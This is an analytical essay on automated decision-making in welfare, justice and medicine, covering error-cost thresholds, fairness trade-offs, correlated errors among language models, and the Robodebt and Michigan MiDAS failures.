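Testing the scores against costs would never have revealed this, however many patients the test covered. The researchers found it only because they also had laboratory results and diagnoses to compare with the scores. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%. The problem was fairly easy to fix once someone had noticed it. In Simon's terms, predicting costs was a factual question, but using them to stand for need was a value judgment, though it looked technical.

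### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics think failures like these result from a bad method. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The definition covers bail scores and programs that screen job applicants or families suspected of child neglect, but not a program that checks whether a form has arrived. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important applications, and argued that all eight have the same seven problems.

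Three of the problems are familiar: designers measure the wrong outcome, social outcomes are hard to predict, and a program's training data rarely match the people it will be used to judge. The critics add that a program can work less well for some groups than for others in ways its designers cannot fix by changing the program alone. People also change their behaviour to suit the program, as applicants do when they fill a CV with words that a screening program scores highly. A proper appeals process costs money, which reduces the savings that made the program attractive.

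Their most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A program may correctly predict that a defendant will miss his court date, but the judge must still decide whether jail is the right response, or whether a text message and bus fare would get him there. The data also record outcomes that people had already influenced by acting on their expectations. Dawes gave the related example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, neglects them, and gets the small tip he predicted.

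A decade of records from Wisconsin supports this objection. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines a statewide system that scores pupils by their risk of dropping out. The scores were accurate, but there was little evidence that they had raised graduation rates. Officials could have targeted help about as well based on pupils' schools and districts, since dropouts were concentrated in poor ones.

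Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to prove their tools do no harm before anyone uses them. They do not claim that human decisions are better, which is the weakest point in their argument. Someone still has to decide about bail if the program is not used. A judge also relies on a prediction of the defendant's behaviour, usually a less consistent one, and most of the seven problems apply to her as well. If only the program has to meet a burden of proof, the judge will keep deciding and her mistakes will continue.

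*Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, replies to the point about decisions by separating choices that depend on causes from choices that depend mainly on a forecast. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know if dancing causes rain, while someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain. The paper's medical example is hip replacement, which brings months of pain before it helps and is therefore a poor choice for a patient who will die within the year. Much of what the surgeon needs is a forecast of survival.

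The objection and the reply can both be right because they describe different decisions. Flagging a pupil as a likely dropout is useful only if the school can offer effective help. Bail falls between decisions that need only a prediction and those that also require knowing whether an action works. Jail does stop people from missing court, but other measures might too.

Legislators can also choose not to rely on predictions. New York's bail reform, which took effect in January 2020, released most people accused of nonviolent crimes regardless of their predicted risk, though the state has since given judges back some discretion. Julia Dressel approved of the reform, telling Yale Scientific, a student magazine, that decisions before trial should not depend on someone's risk and that nobody should lose their liberty without a fair trial. Making the predictions more accurate would not address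 her objection to using them.

### Language models and physicians

Language models have changed the comparison because they can process ordinary prose, so nobody has to turn a case into numbers first. The most careful tests have been in medicine.

Models now do very well on written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The doctor or the model starts with a short summary, asks questions and orders tests, and pays a notional price for each test. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists working without the colleagues, books or search engines that a doctor would normally turn to for a baffling case. The journal also picks cases for being unusual,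 so the results are weak evidence of how often the system would needlessly alarm a patient with a cold.

Good doctors disagree about treatment, so it is harder to score than diagnosis. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians written cases requiring decisions about patient care, with scoring criteria that experts had agreed on beforehand. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it.

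Real emergency patients are a harder test than prepared cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior physicians on the records of 79 patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians received exactly what the hospital had written down at each stage. At triage, when the least information was available, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 66% of the patients, compared with 54% and 48% for the physicians. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing their source. Nobody had tidied up the records, so this is good evidence that the models can reason from messy notes.

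The test still used written notes rather than live patients. A nurse had already looked at each patient and decided what was worth writing down. The doctors who examined biopsies for Hodgkin's disease were good at that kind of observation but poor at drawing a conclusion from what they saw, so a model given finished notes is being compared with people on the part of the work they do worst. In a live consultation, someone also has to notice that the patient is grey in the face, or ask again about their drinking.

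Researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested a diagnostic AI called AMIE in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026). About 100 patients typed their symptoms to AMIE before seeing their own doctor, while a physician watched each conversation and could stop it. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Graders who did not know which work was AMIE's rated its diagnoses and the doctors' as similar in quality, but considered the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The diagnostic result is respectable given that only the doctors could examine the patients, though one clinic and 100 patients are too few to show how often AMIE would miss something rare and deadly.

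The largest study of live care tested a model as an assistant to clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the research. The program checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program than among those who did not. Among patients who reported back afterwards, those whose clinicians had the program were not measurably more likely to feel better. The benefit to patients is therefore unproven, although this measure may miss the effect of fewer errors because many minor illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does.

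Patients who consult a model on their own can reach much less accurate conclusions than the model would. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Given the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than those who used whatever they normally would. The people using models left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion among several.

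All these studies used models that companies have since replaced. Newer ones would probably score higher on the written cases, but they would be little help to a patient who forgets to mention the stiff neck unless they also asked better questions.

### Fine numbers and accurate ones

Computers often give very precise answers. A program called nH Predict, used by an American insurer, predicted that one elderly patient would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. The decimal comes from how the program prints its results, not from a measurement, and a forecast of "two to five weeks" could be much more accurate.

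Suppose a program has records of 100 earlier defendants who resemble the present one, and 37 of them missed court. Even if nothing has changed since, chance alone means the true rate for such people could easily be anywhere from about 28% to 46%, so the extra digit in a score of 37.4% adds no information. The score also describes the group, not the individual defendant. According to *Precision justice* (2025), these tools are supposed to identify what an individual needs by comparing him with records of people "like" him. Somebody chose which similarities count, and a different choice would put the same man in a group with a different rate.

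Using less precise weights can make a prediction more accurate. *Psychological AI* describes a rule for predicting missed court appearances. The rule's designers selected a few useful factors, fitted weights to them, and rounded the weights to small whole numbers. For the reason Dawes gave, the fitted weights partly reflected chance patterns in the old cases, and rounding removes some of them. Rounding also lets a judge add up the points in her head.

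### What a claimed gain has to show

Suppose a company offers a benefits office a program that identifies fraud with 95% accuracy. The office should first ask what the company counted as fraud. If the company's records list only the fraud that investigators found, the program may have learned whom investigators tend to suspect. The records may also count honest mistakes on a complicated form as fraud.

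The company's figure may come from another city, or from years when the rules were different. The office can test the program on its own claims for a few months without acting on the results, so nobody's income is at risk. It then has to investigate a random selection of claims, including ones the program passed. Otherwise it won't learn how much fraud the program missed, just as judges never learn what jailed defendants would have done. This takes more checking than managers might expect, because only 20 of the 9,330 passed claims in the earlier example were fraudulent, and a random check of 1,000 of them would find about two.

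A good result in this trial would show that the program can rank claims, but not what would happen once officials used it. They may trust it too much or ignore it, and claimants may learn what makes it flag a claim. The office could introduce the program in randomly chosen branches and compare them with the other branches on money recovered and the number of honest people put under suspicion.

The office must also compare the program with what it would otherwise do, such as keeping its present staff and backlog or spending the program's budget on more staff. The comparison should include a simple rule with two or three factors that anyone can add up. If the rule catches as much fraud as the program without troubling a larger number of honest claimants, the office should use the rule, because its staff can explain it and a claimant can dispute it.

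## Weighing one kind of error against another

A benefits office can use a trial to measure how many frauds a program catches and how many honest claimants it troubles, but someone must still judge how many honest claimants the office should be willing to trouble for each fraud caught. The office can then easily calculate how probable fraud must be before it should act.

### Setting the threshold

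Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a claim is fraudulent, and the office can either stop the payment or keep paying. Call the cost of wrongly stopping an honest claimant's payment c_FP, the cost of a false positive, and the cost of paying a fraud c_FN, the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the office stops the payment, the claimant is honest with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·c_FP. If it pays, the expected cost is p·c_FN. Stopping does less expected harm when (1 − p)·c_FP is smaller than p·c_FN, which means when

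p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If wrongly stopping a payment is four times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim, the threshold for stopping a payment is an 80% chance of fraud. Five claimants who each have an 80% chance of being fraudulent will include, on average, four frauds and one honest person. Stopping all five payments does four units of harm to the honest person, and making all five does one unit of harm for each of the four frauds, so the two choices are equally bad.

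The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the office doesn't have to measure how bad either is on its own. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, though programmers often use it without thinking of it as a choice. The English judge William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.91.

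The computer scientist Charles Elkan proved a general version of the rule, and *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) points out that the threshold depends only on the costs, not on the data. The base rate matters because it affects the probabilities. In the earlier example, 26.9% of the claims that the program flagged were fraudulent. If a wrongful stop counts four times as much as a missed fraud, stopping every flagged payment would cost 1,980 units, from 490 wrongful stops and 20 missed frauds, while paying everybody would cost 200.

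Flags that are much too unreliable to justify stopping anyone's payments could still be a good way to choose claims for a closer look. If needlessly examining an honest claim is a tenth as bad as missing a fraud, a claim is worth examining when its probability of fraud is above 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The typical flagged claim is well above that threshold.

*To do or not to do* (2021) warns that the probabilities also have to be calibrated, so scores that only rank the cases are not enough. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes how to avoid this requirement by trying many thresholds on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. The office would still need to know how those cases turned out, and someone would still have to supply the costs.

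### Why fewer errors can be worse

Suppose the office's clerks decide the 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. They miss 100 frauds and wrongly stop 98 payments. The office then retunes its program to flag fewer people and lets it stop payments by itself. The program misses 30 frauds and wrongly stops 147 payments.

| | Frauds missed | Payments wrongly stopped | Total errors | Cost if a wrongful stop counts 4 |
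|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 100 | 98 | 198 | 492 |
| Retuned program | 30 | 147 | 177 | 618 |
| Paying everybody | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The program makes fewer errors than the clerks and catches 170 frauds, compared with their 100. Its precision is also slightly higher, at 53.6% against 50.5%. But along with the 70 extra frauds it catches, it makes 49 more wrongful stops. If a wrongful stop is more than about 1.43 times (70/49) as bad as a missed fraud, replacing the clerks with the program does more harm than good.

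In the last row, where the ratio is four, the office would do less harm by stopping nobody than by using either the program or the clerks, because only about half of the people whose payments it stops are frauds and the threshold is 80%. Paying everybody does less harm than the program once the ratio exceeds about 1.16, so with these figures the clerks are never the best of the three choices. The table keeps the number of frauds at 200 whatever the office does. An office that never stopped a payment would probably attract more fraud, and some of the clerks' value may lie in deterring it.

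The problem here is the program's threshold. If its probabilities are calibrated, the office can set it to stop only claims with at least an 80% chance of fraud, and the expected harm will then be no greater than if the office paid everybody. Retraining a few dozen clerks to be exactly that cautious would be much harder.

An office that can't agree on a ratio can sometimes compare the program with the clerks without one. It could adjust the program to make 98 wrongful stops, as the clerks do, and then count the frauds the program misses. If that number is below 100, the program is better than the clerks at any ratio. The New York bail study similarly held the number of jailed defendants fixed and looked at the change in crime.

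### Referring doubtful cases to a person

The program could also refer a difficult claim to an official. To decide which claims to refer, the office can use Chow's rule, which the computer scientist C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses a simple version in which every error counts as a loss of 1 and every referral as a loss of c. In that version, the program refers a claim when its probability lies between c and 1 − c.

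The same reasoning works with unequal costs. If wrongly stopping a payment costs 4 and wrongly paying costs 1, stopping has an expected cost of 4(1 − p) and paying has an expected cost of p. Suppose referring a claim costs 0.3. Paying has a lower expected cost than referring when p is below 0.3, and stopping does when 4(1 − p) is below 0.3, that is, when p is above 0.925. The office should therefore pay claims below 0.3, stop those above 0.925 and refer the rest. For a claim at 0.85, a program that could not refer would stop the payment at an expected cost of 0.6, twice the cost of a referral.

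In general, the program should refer claims between c_R/c_FN and 1 − c_R/c_FP, where c_R is the cost of a referral. As c_R rises, the range shrinks from both ends. During a staff shortage, c_R might rise to 0.6, and the range would then run from 0.6 to 0.85. The program would automatically stop claims between 0.85 and 0.925, which an official used to check. A minister who cuts the review staff can therefore increase the number of wrongful stops without anyone changing the program. At a cost of 0.8 the range disappears, because letting the program decide even the most doubtful claim costs no more than referring it.

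The 0.3 assigned to referral has to cover the official's time, the claimant's wait and the harm from any mistakes the official makes, so a value this low is justified only if officials catch the program's errors.

*Classification with Rejection* emphasizes that the program doesn't need exact probabilities, because it only has to know which side of each boundary a claim falls on. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. These points are compatible, because an estimate of 0.6 can be wrong by 0.1 and the claim will still go to an official, but the same error at 0.9 could lead to an automatic stop.

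The costs are also often hard to estimate, according to *MOBA* (2019), which discusses models that limit the share of cases a program may refer. Such a limit suits an office that knows its staff can check 300 claims a month but does not know what a referral costs. The office would refer the 300 claims for which an automatic decision has the highest expected cost.

### Who sets the costs

The judgment that a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud is one of Simon's value premises, so data on past claims cannot establish it. In many offices nobody has stated this ratio, but anyone who knows the threshold can calculate it, because a threshold of t implies that a false positive is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. A supplier who sets the threshold at 0.6 has decided that cutting off an honest claimant is one and a half times as bad as paying a fraudulent one. An office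 could publish the ratio in one sentence, and legislators and claimants could then debate it without understanding the program.

The people who choose the ratio are usually affected by only one kind of error. Fraudulent claims that the office pays appear in its accounts, but the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrongful stop, such as borrowing money, missing rent or going without heating. An office under pressure to save money is therefore likely to set the ratio too low. A claimants' organization might set it too high, since it does not pay for the frauds. Elected legislators are better placed to choose than either, provided that they hear from people who have been cut off as well as from the department.

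A wrongful stop also harms some claimants more than others. Two weeks without benefit may be a nuisance for someone with savings but a disaster for someone without. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that a program can use a different threshold for each case. With ratios of 2 and 10, the thresholds for these two claimants would be about 0.67 and 0.91. This is consistent with the calculation, but the office would have to ask people more questions about their private finances, and it would cut off those with savings on weaker evidence. Many people would object to that even if it reduced the total harm.

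### Adding up harms to different people

The calculation also assumes that harms to different people can be added together. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that this kind of sum extends to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense for one person. A patient may reasonably accept a painful operation for better health later, because she gets both the pain and the benefit. But an honest claimant who loses her income gets no benefit from the frauds that the office stops elsewhere.

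Suppose each of the 70 extra frauds would have cost $1,000, and five million taxpayers share the saving. Each taxpayer gains 1.4 cents, while 49 people wrongly lose their payments. If harms and benefits simply add up, one-cent gains to enough taxpayers can justify almost any harm to the 49.

But someone who refuses to add up gains and losses across people would have trouble running a benefits office. Any system that stops payments will sometimes stop the wrong one, so a rule that no honest claimant may suffer for the sake of the total would prevent the office from acting against fraud. The office could also spend the $70,000 it saves on a few families who badly need it, rather than returning it to taxpayers a cent at a time. Those families' claims on the money would then be comparable in strength to those of the people it cut off.

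A reasonable compromise is to compare systems by their total harm but limit what the chosen system may do to any one person. For example, the office could consider only programs that wrongly stop at most 10 of the 9,800 honest claimants, then choose the one that misses the fewest frauds. It could also guarantee each person wrongly stopped a warning, a hearing and full repayment. Some innocent people would still be harmed, and somebody would have to choose the cap, but the office could not exceed it just because fraud had become more expensive.

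### Why error rates cannot all be equal

An office may also want its program to treat different groups of claimants equally. This is hard because there are several error rates to equalize, and these goals conflict.

Suppose that two groups each make 10,000 claims, with fraud in 10% of group A's and 20% of group B's. The program catches 80% of the frauds in each group and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants. In group A it flags 800 frauds and 450 honest people, so its precision is 64%. In group B it flags 1,600 frauds and 400 honest people, so its precision is 80%. A flag is therefore weaker evidence against someone in group A, even though the program's error rates are the same for both groups.

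To give group A the same 80% precision while still catching 800 frauds, the program must wrongly flag only 200 of its honest members, or 2.2%. Honest people in group B would then be more than twice as likely as those in group A to come under suspicion. No cleverer program can escape this. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

b / (1 − b) = [precision / (1 − precision)] · (f / s),

where b is the base rate, s the share of frauds caught and f the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged. If precision, s and f are the same in two groups, b must be the same too. The only useful exception is a program that never flags an honest person.

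The dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, was largely about this conflict. The news organization ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending was more common among the black defendants in the data.

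The advantage of a single threshold with calibrated probabilities is that the office treats two people with the same evidence against them the same way. To equalize the share of honest people it flags in each group, the office would need a higher threshold for group B. A claimant in group A with an 80% chance of fraud might then lose her payment while one in group B with the same chance kept his. Which inequality is worse depends partly on what a flag leads to. If it leads to serious harm, honest people have good reason to care most about their chance of suffering that harm.

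The arithmetic doesn't justify every gap between groups. A program may do worse for one group because it has poorer records of that group, and the office can correct this. The base rates may also be wrong. Investigators who have looked harder at group B for years will have found more fraud there, even if the two groups are equally honest.

### Errors that occur together

The calculations so far have used only the average number of errors, but two systems with the same average can differ greatly in how bad a bad year is.

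Suppose that a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is 14. The office will almost always see between 160 and 240 errors. But errors are often correlated, meaning that they occur together because many cases pass through the same rule or model. If N is the number of cases, e the error rate and r the correlation between the errors in any two cases, the standard deviation is

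√( N·e·(1 − e)·[1 + (N − 1)·r] ).

If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.1, the standard deviation of the yearly number of errors rises from 14 to about 443. The average is still 200, and the number of errors can't fall below zero, so most years have few errors and an occasional year has very many. A rule that made no errors in five years out of six and about 1,200 in the sixth would have roughly this average and standard deviation. An office that tested the rule in a year without errors would wrongly conclude that it never makes any.

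People make correlated errors too. Clerks share a rulebook and a manager, and often the same prejudices. But each clerk's personal habits affect only that clerk's claims. If 50 clerks each decide 200 of the claims, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each clerk's claims and zero between clerks, the standard deviation of the total number of errors is 64.

But clerks who make different mistakes also treat similar people differently. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reported that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. A single program would have treated identical files alike. Inconsistency also reduces accuracy, since Dawes's formulas did better than the people whose judgments they copied largely because the formulas were consistent.

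A mistake that affects everyone is easier to find and correct. An official who notices that a program wrongly counts a certain allowance as income can search for every claimant with that allowance and repay them all, while a thousand unrelated mistakes by clerks might take a thousand appeals to discover. On the other hand, someone wrongly turned away by one clerk can apply again and may get a better one, whereas a single program will give her the same answer every time.

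Correlated errors are therefore most dangerous where an office corrects its mistakes slowly. If the office investigates complaints within weeks and has the money to repay people, a consistent program is usually better than inconsistent clerks. If it treats every complaint as an isolated case, a single bad assumption in the program can hurt people for years.

### Language models that share mistakes

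A second program can check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases. Both will be wrong in about 4 cases if their errors are independent, but in about 102 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The office will have no warning of these shared errors because the programs agree.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to another set of 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group of models and 60% of the time in the smaller one. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time.

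Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also tend to pick them, so models can be expected to share more errors than they would by choosing at random. But tempting answers do not explain all of the similarity. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors than unrelated ones. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them with different designs. According to the same paper, Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies with more accurate ones, so there is little reason to expect their errors to have become more varied.

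This is a problem for an office that uses one model to test another. When the researchers had a model grade other models' answers, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it made the same ones. They suggest checking the grader against cases whose correct answers are known.

One simulation of a labour market used real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview anywhere. When each firm picked its language model at random, about 20% received none.

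Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job rather than victims of an error. In an earlier paper, two of the researchers, Peng and Garg, argue that a shared model can even benefit applicants on average. Firms that all want the same people still have to fill their vacancies, so a similar number of applicants find work, and those with several offers can choose the job they prefer. This argument applies better to jobs than to benefits. An employer that loses its first choice will hire someone else, but a benefits office doesn't have a fixed number of payments to hand out, and a claimant it wrongly rejects has no rival office to try.

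### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation, not artificial intelligence, to recover welfare overpayments, and the calculation went wrong in the same way for hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, published by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces much of the commission's overview, and the following account comes mostly from that overview. Amounts are in Australian dollars.

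The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that people declared to it with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and an officer would read each one, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. In Chow's terms, the department referred doubtful cases to a human officer. Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, it planned to deal with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without involving its staff.

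The employers' figures often covered a whole year, but benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight. The system estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the total evenly. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of $13,000, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of $500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system calculates that the department overpaid her by $175 a fortnight and that she owes $2,275, when she actually owes nothing.

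Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits often don't. An expert who reported to the commission wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The errors were therefore concentrated among people with irregular work, whom the benefits were meant to support in weeks when they earned little.

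The department also reversed the burden of proof. Before Robodebt, its officers had to show that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show that it did not, sometimes for work five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If recipients did not respond, the system averaged their income, raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

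Failing to reply was very poor evidence of a debt. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and the department wrote to some former claimants at addresses they might have left years before. If people who owe money and people who do not are equally likely to miss a letter, a missing reply does not change the probability of a debt. Others replied and confirmed, as requested, that their employer's annual figure was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

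From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By Christmas the newspapers were full of people with debts that were obviously wrong, so the shared error was easy to see, but the government took another three years to stop. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging on everybody else.

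The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and was satisfied that it raised accurate debts based on the information available. Such a claim of accuracy can mean little, because checking that a system follows its rules does not show whether the rules are right. The software had some ordinary faults, such as counting the same earnings twice, but its main rule, averaging, was wrong even when it worked as its designers intended. The welfare department's own lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The government did not stop raising debts this way until November 2019, after two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court and the government's chief legal adviser had concluded that averages alone could not establish a debt.

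The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. Counts of those affected differ. *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised debts against about 433,000 people, while the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

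Neither figure measures false positives exactly, because the refunds went to everyone whose debt relied on averaging, including people who had been overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a category for people whose debts, when recalculated with better evidence, were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered. Nobody knows how many of the debts a proper check would have confirmed, or how many would have been worth collecting.

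The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Two of its 57 recommendations concern automated decisions in general. They say that departments should give people a clear way to have these decisions reviewed, explain the process in plain language, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government should consider empowering a body to monitor and audit automated systems. Publishing the rules would have been unusually effective against Robodebt, because anyone with irregular work could have seen what was wrong with averaging income.

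The first class action ended in a $112 million settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. Two members of the class challenged it in 2024 because the royal commission had since uncovered evidence that their lawyers had not seen. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, and the court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. With legal and administrative costs, the new settlement totals up to $548.5 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the lawyers administering it expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying people who want an individual assessment from mid-2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says that about 125,000 people will receive compensation.

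Robodebt has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. The government had expected the whole package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, but its forecast included only the money it would recover, not the cost of errors.

The settlement also shows that a single figure for c_FP can describe the harm badly. The government settled without admitting liability, and the court notice proposed fixed payments of between $350 and $1,750 for most people, and up to $50,000 for those who could show that a debt had contributed to an injury or psychiatric illness. A separate category covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt claim had materially contributed to that death. An office that estimates the average harm of a wrongful debt from a typical case will miss these people, because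 most claimants are merely angry and out of pocket.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

At about the same time, the US state of Michigan used a program called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment insurance. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), it produced fraud accusations against 49,910 people in 62,784 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines were added automatically.

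Sources give very different figures for how often MiDAS was wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) said the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. Michigan Building Trades, a union publication, reported a few months later that the completed review had reversed 85% of the accusations. The most quoted figure is 93%, which InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says applies to findings that no person had reviewed. This is the share of accusations that were false, not the share of all claims that MiDAS got wrong, although news reports call it an error rate. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

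In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action that, according to the State of Michigan (2022), alleged the agency had used the system to seize people's property without due process. The Michigan cases involved accusations of fraud, whereas Robodebt's notices usually claimed only that someone owed money.

If 93% of the unreviewed accusations were false, 7% were right. Accusing all those people made sense only if missing a fraud was more than 13 times as bad as falsely accusing someone of it and fining them. Probably no one in Michigan would have agreed to that ratio if it had been written down.

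## Decisions that cannot be undone

Australia could refund the money it wrongly collected under Robodebt, but it could not restore the health of people whom the debts made ill. An office can allow for some of this harm by giving more weight to wrongful stops, which raises the threshold for acting. But applying a threshold takes into account only what the office knows today. If an action is irreversible and the office will know more next year, it may do better to wait, even when acting now has the better average result.

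### The value of waiting

Economists first analyzed irreversible decisions using examples of land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that permanently destroy a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a highway around Paris that would run through public forests. Planners who spare a forest can still build the road next year, but if they build it and then discover that people valued the forest more than expected, they can't get the forest back. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

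Suppose a benefits office could hand all its fraud decisions to a program. Not delegating is worth 0, and delegating would produce a gain of 5 in the first year, in units that combine money and harm. After that, there is a 0.7 probability that the program suits the office's claimants and produces a further gain of 20, and a 0.3 probability that it does not and produces a loss of 40. The office will know whether the program suits its claimants by the end of the first year.

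| Choice | Immediate gain of 5 | Immediate gain of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate now, with no way back | 5 + 0.7·20 − 0.3·40 = 7 | 17 |
| Wait a year, then delegate only if the news is good | 0.7·20 = 14 | 14 |
| Delegate now, and withdraw if the news is bad | 5 + 0.7·20 = 19 | 29 |

With the smaller gain, waiting is worth twice as much as irreversible delegation, because an office that waits never suffers the loss of 40. An office that used only averages would instead delegate now for 7, because it would value waiting at only 2, the average value of the program's later results. That calculation wrongly assumes that the office would delegate next year regardless of what it learned by waiting.

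Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have calculated this way. If B is the uncertain later benefit of delegating, the option value of waiting is

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. In the first term the office sees B and then chooses, while in the second it chooses on the basis of the average. The difference is never negative, because someone who sees B first can still make the choice they would have made without seeing it. Here it is 14 − 2, or 12.

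The office should therefore delegate at once if the immediate gain is above 12. With a gain of 15, irreversible delegation is worth 17 and waiting is worth only 14. Delay also causes harm, some of it irreversible. If driverless cars prevent deaths, a city that waits another year for better evidence cannot bring back the people human drivers kill in the meantime.

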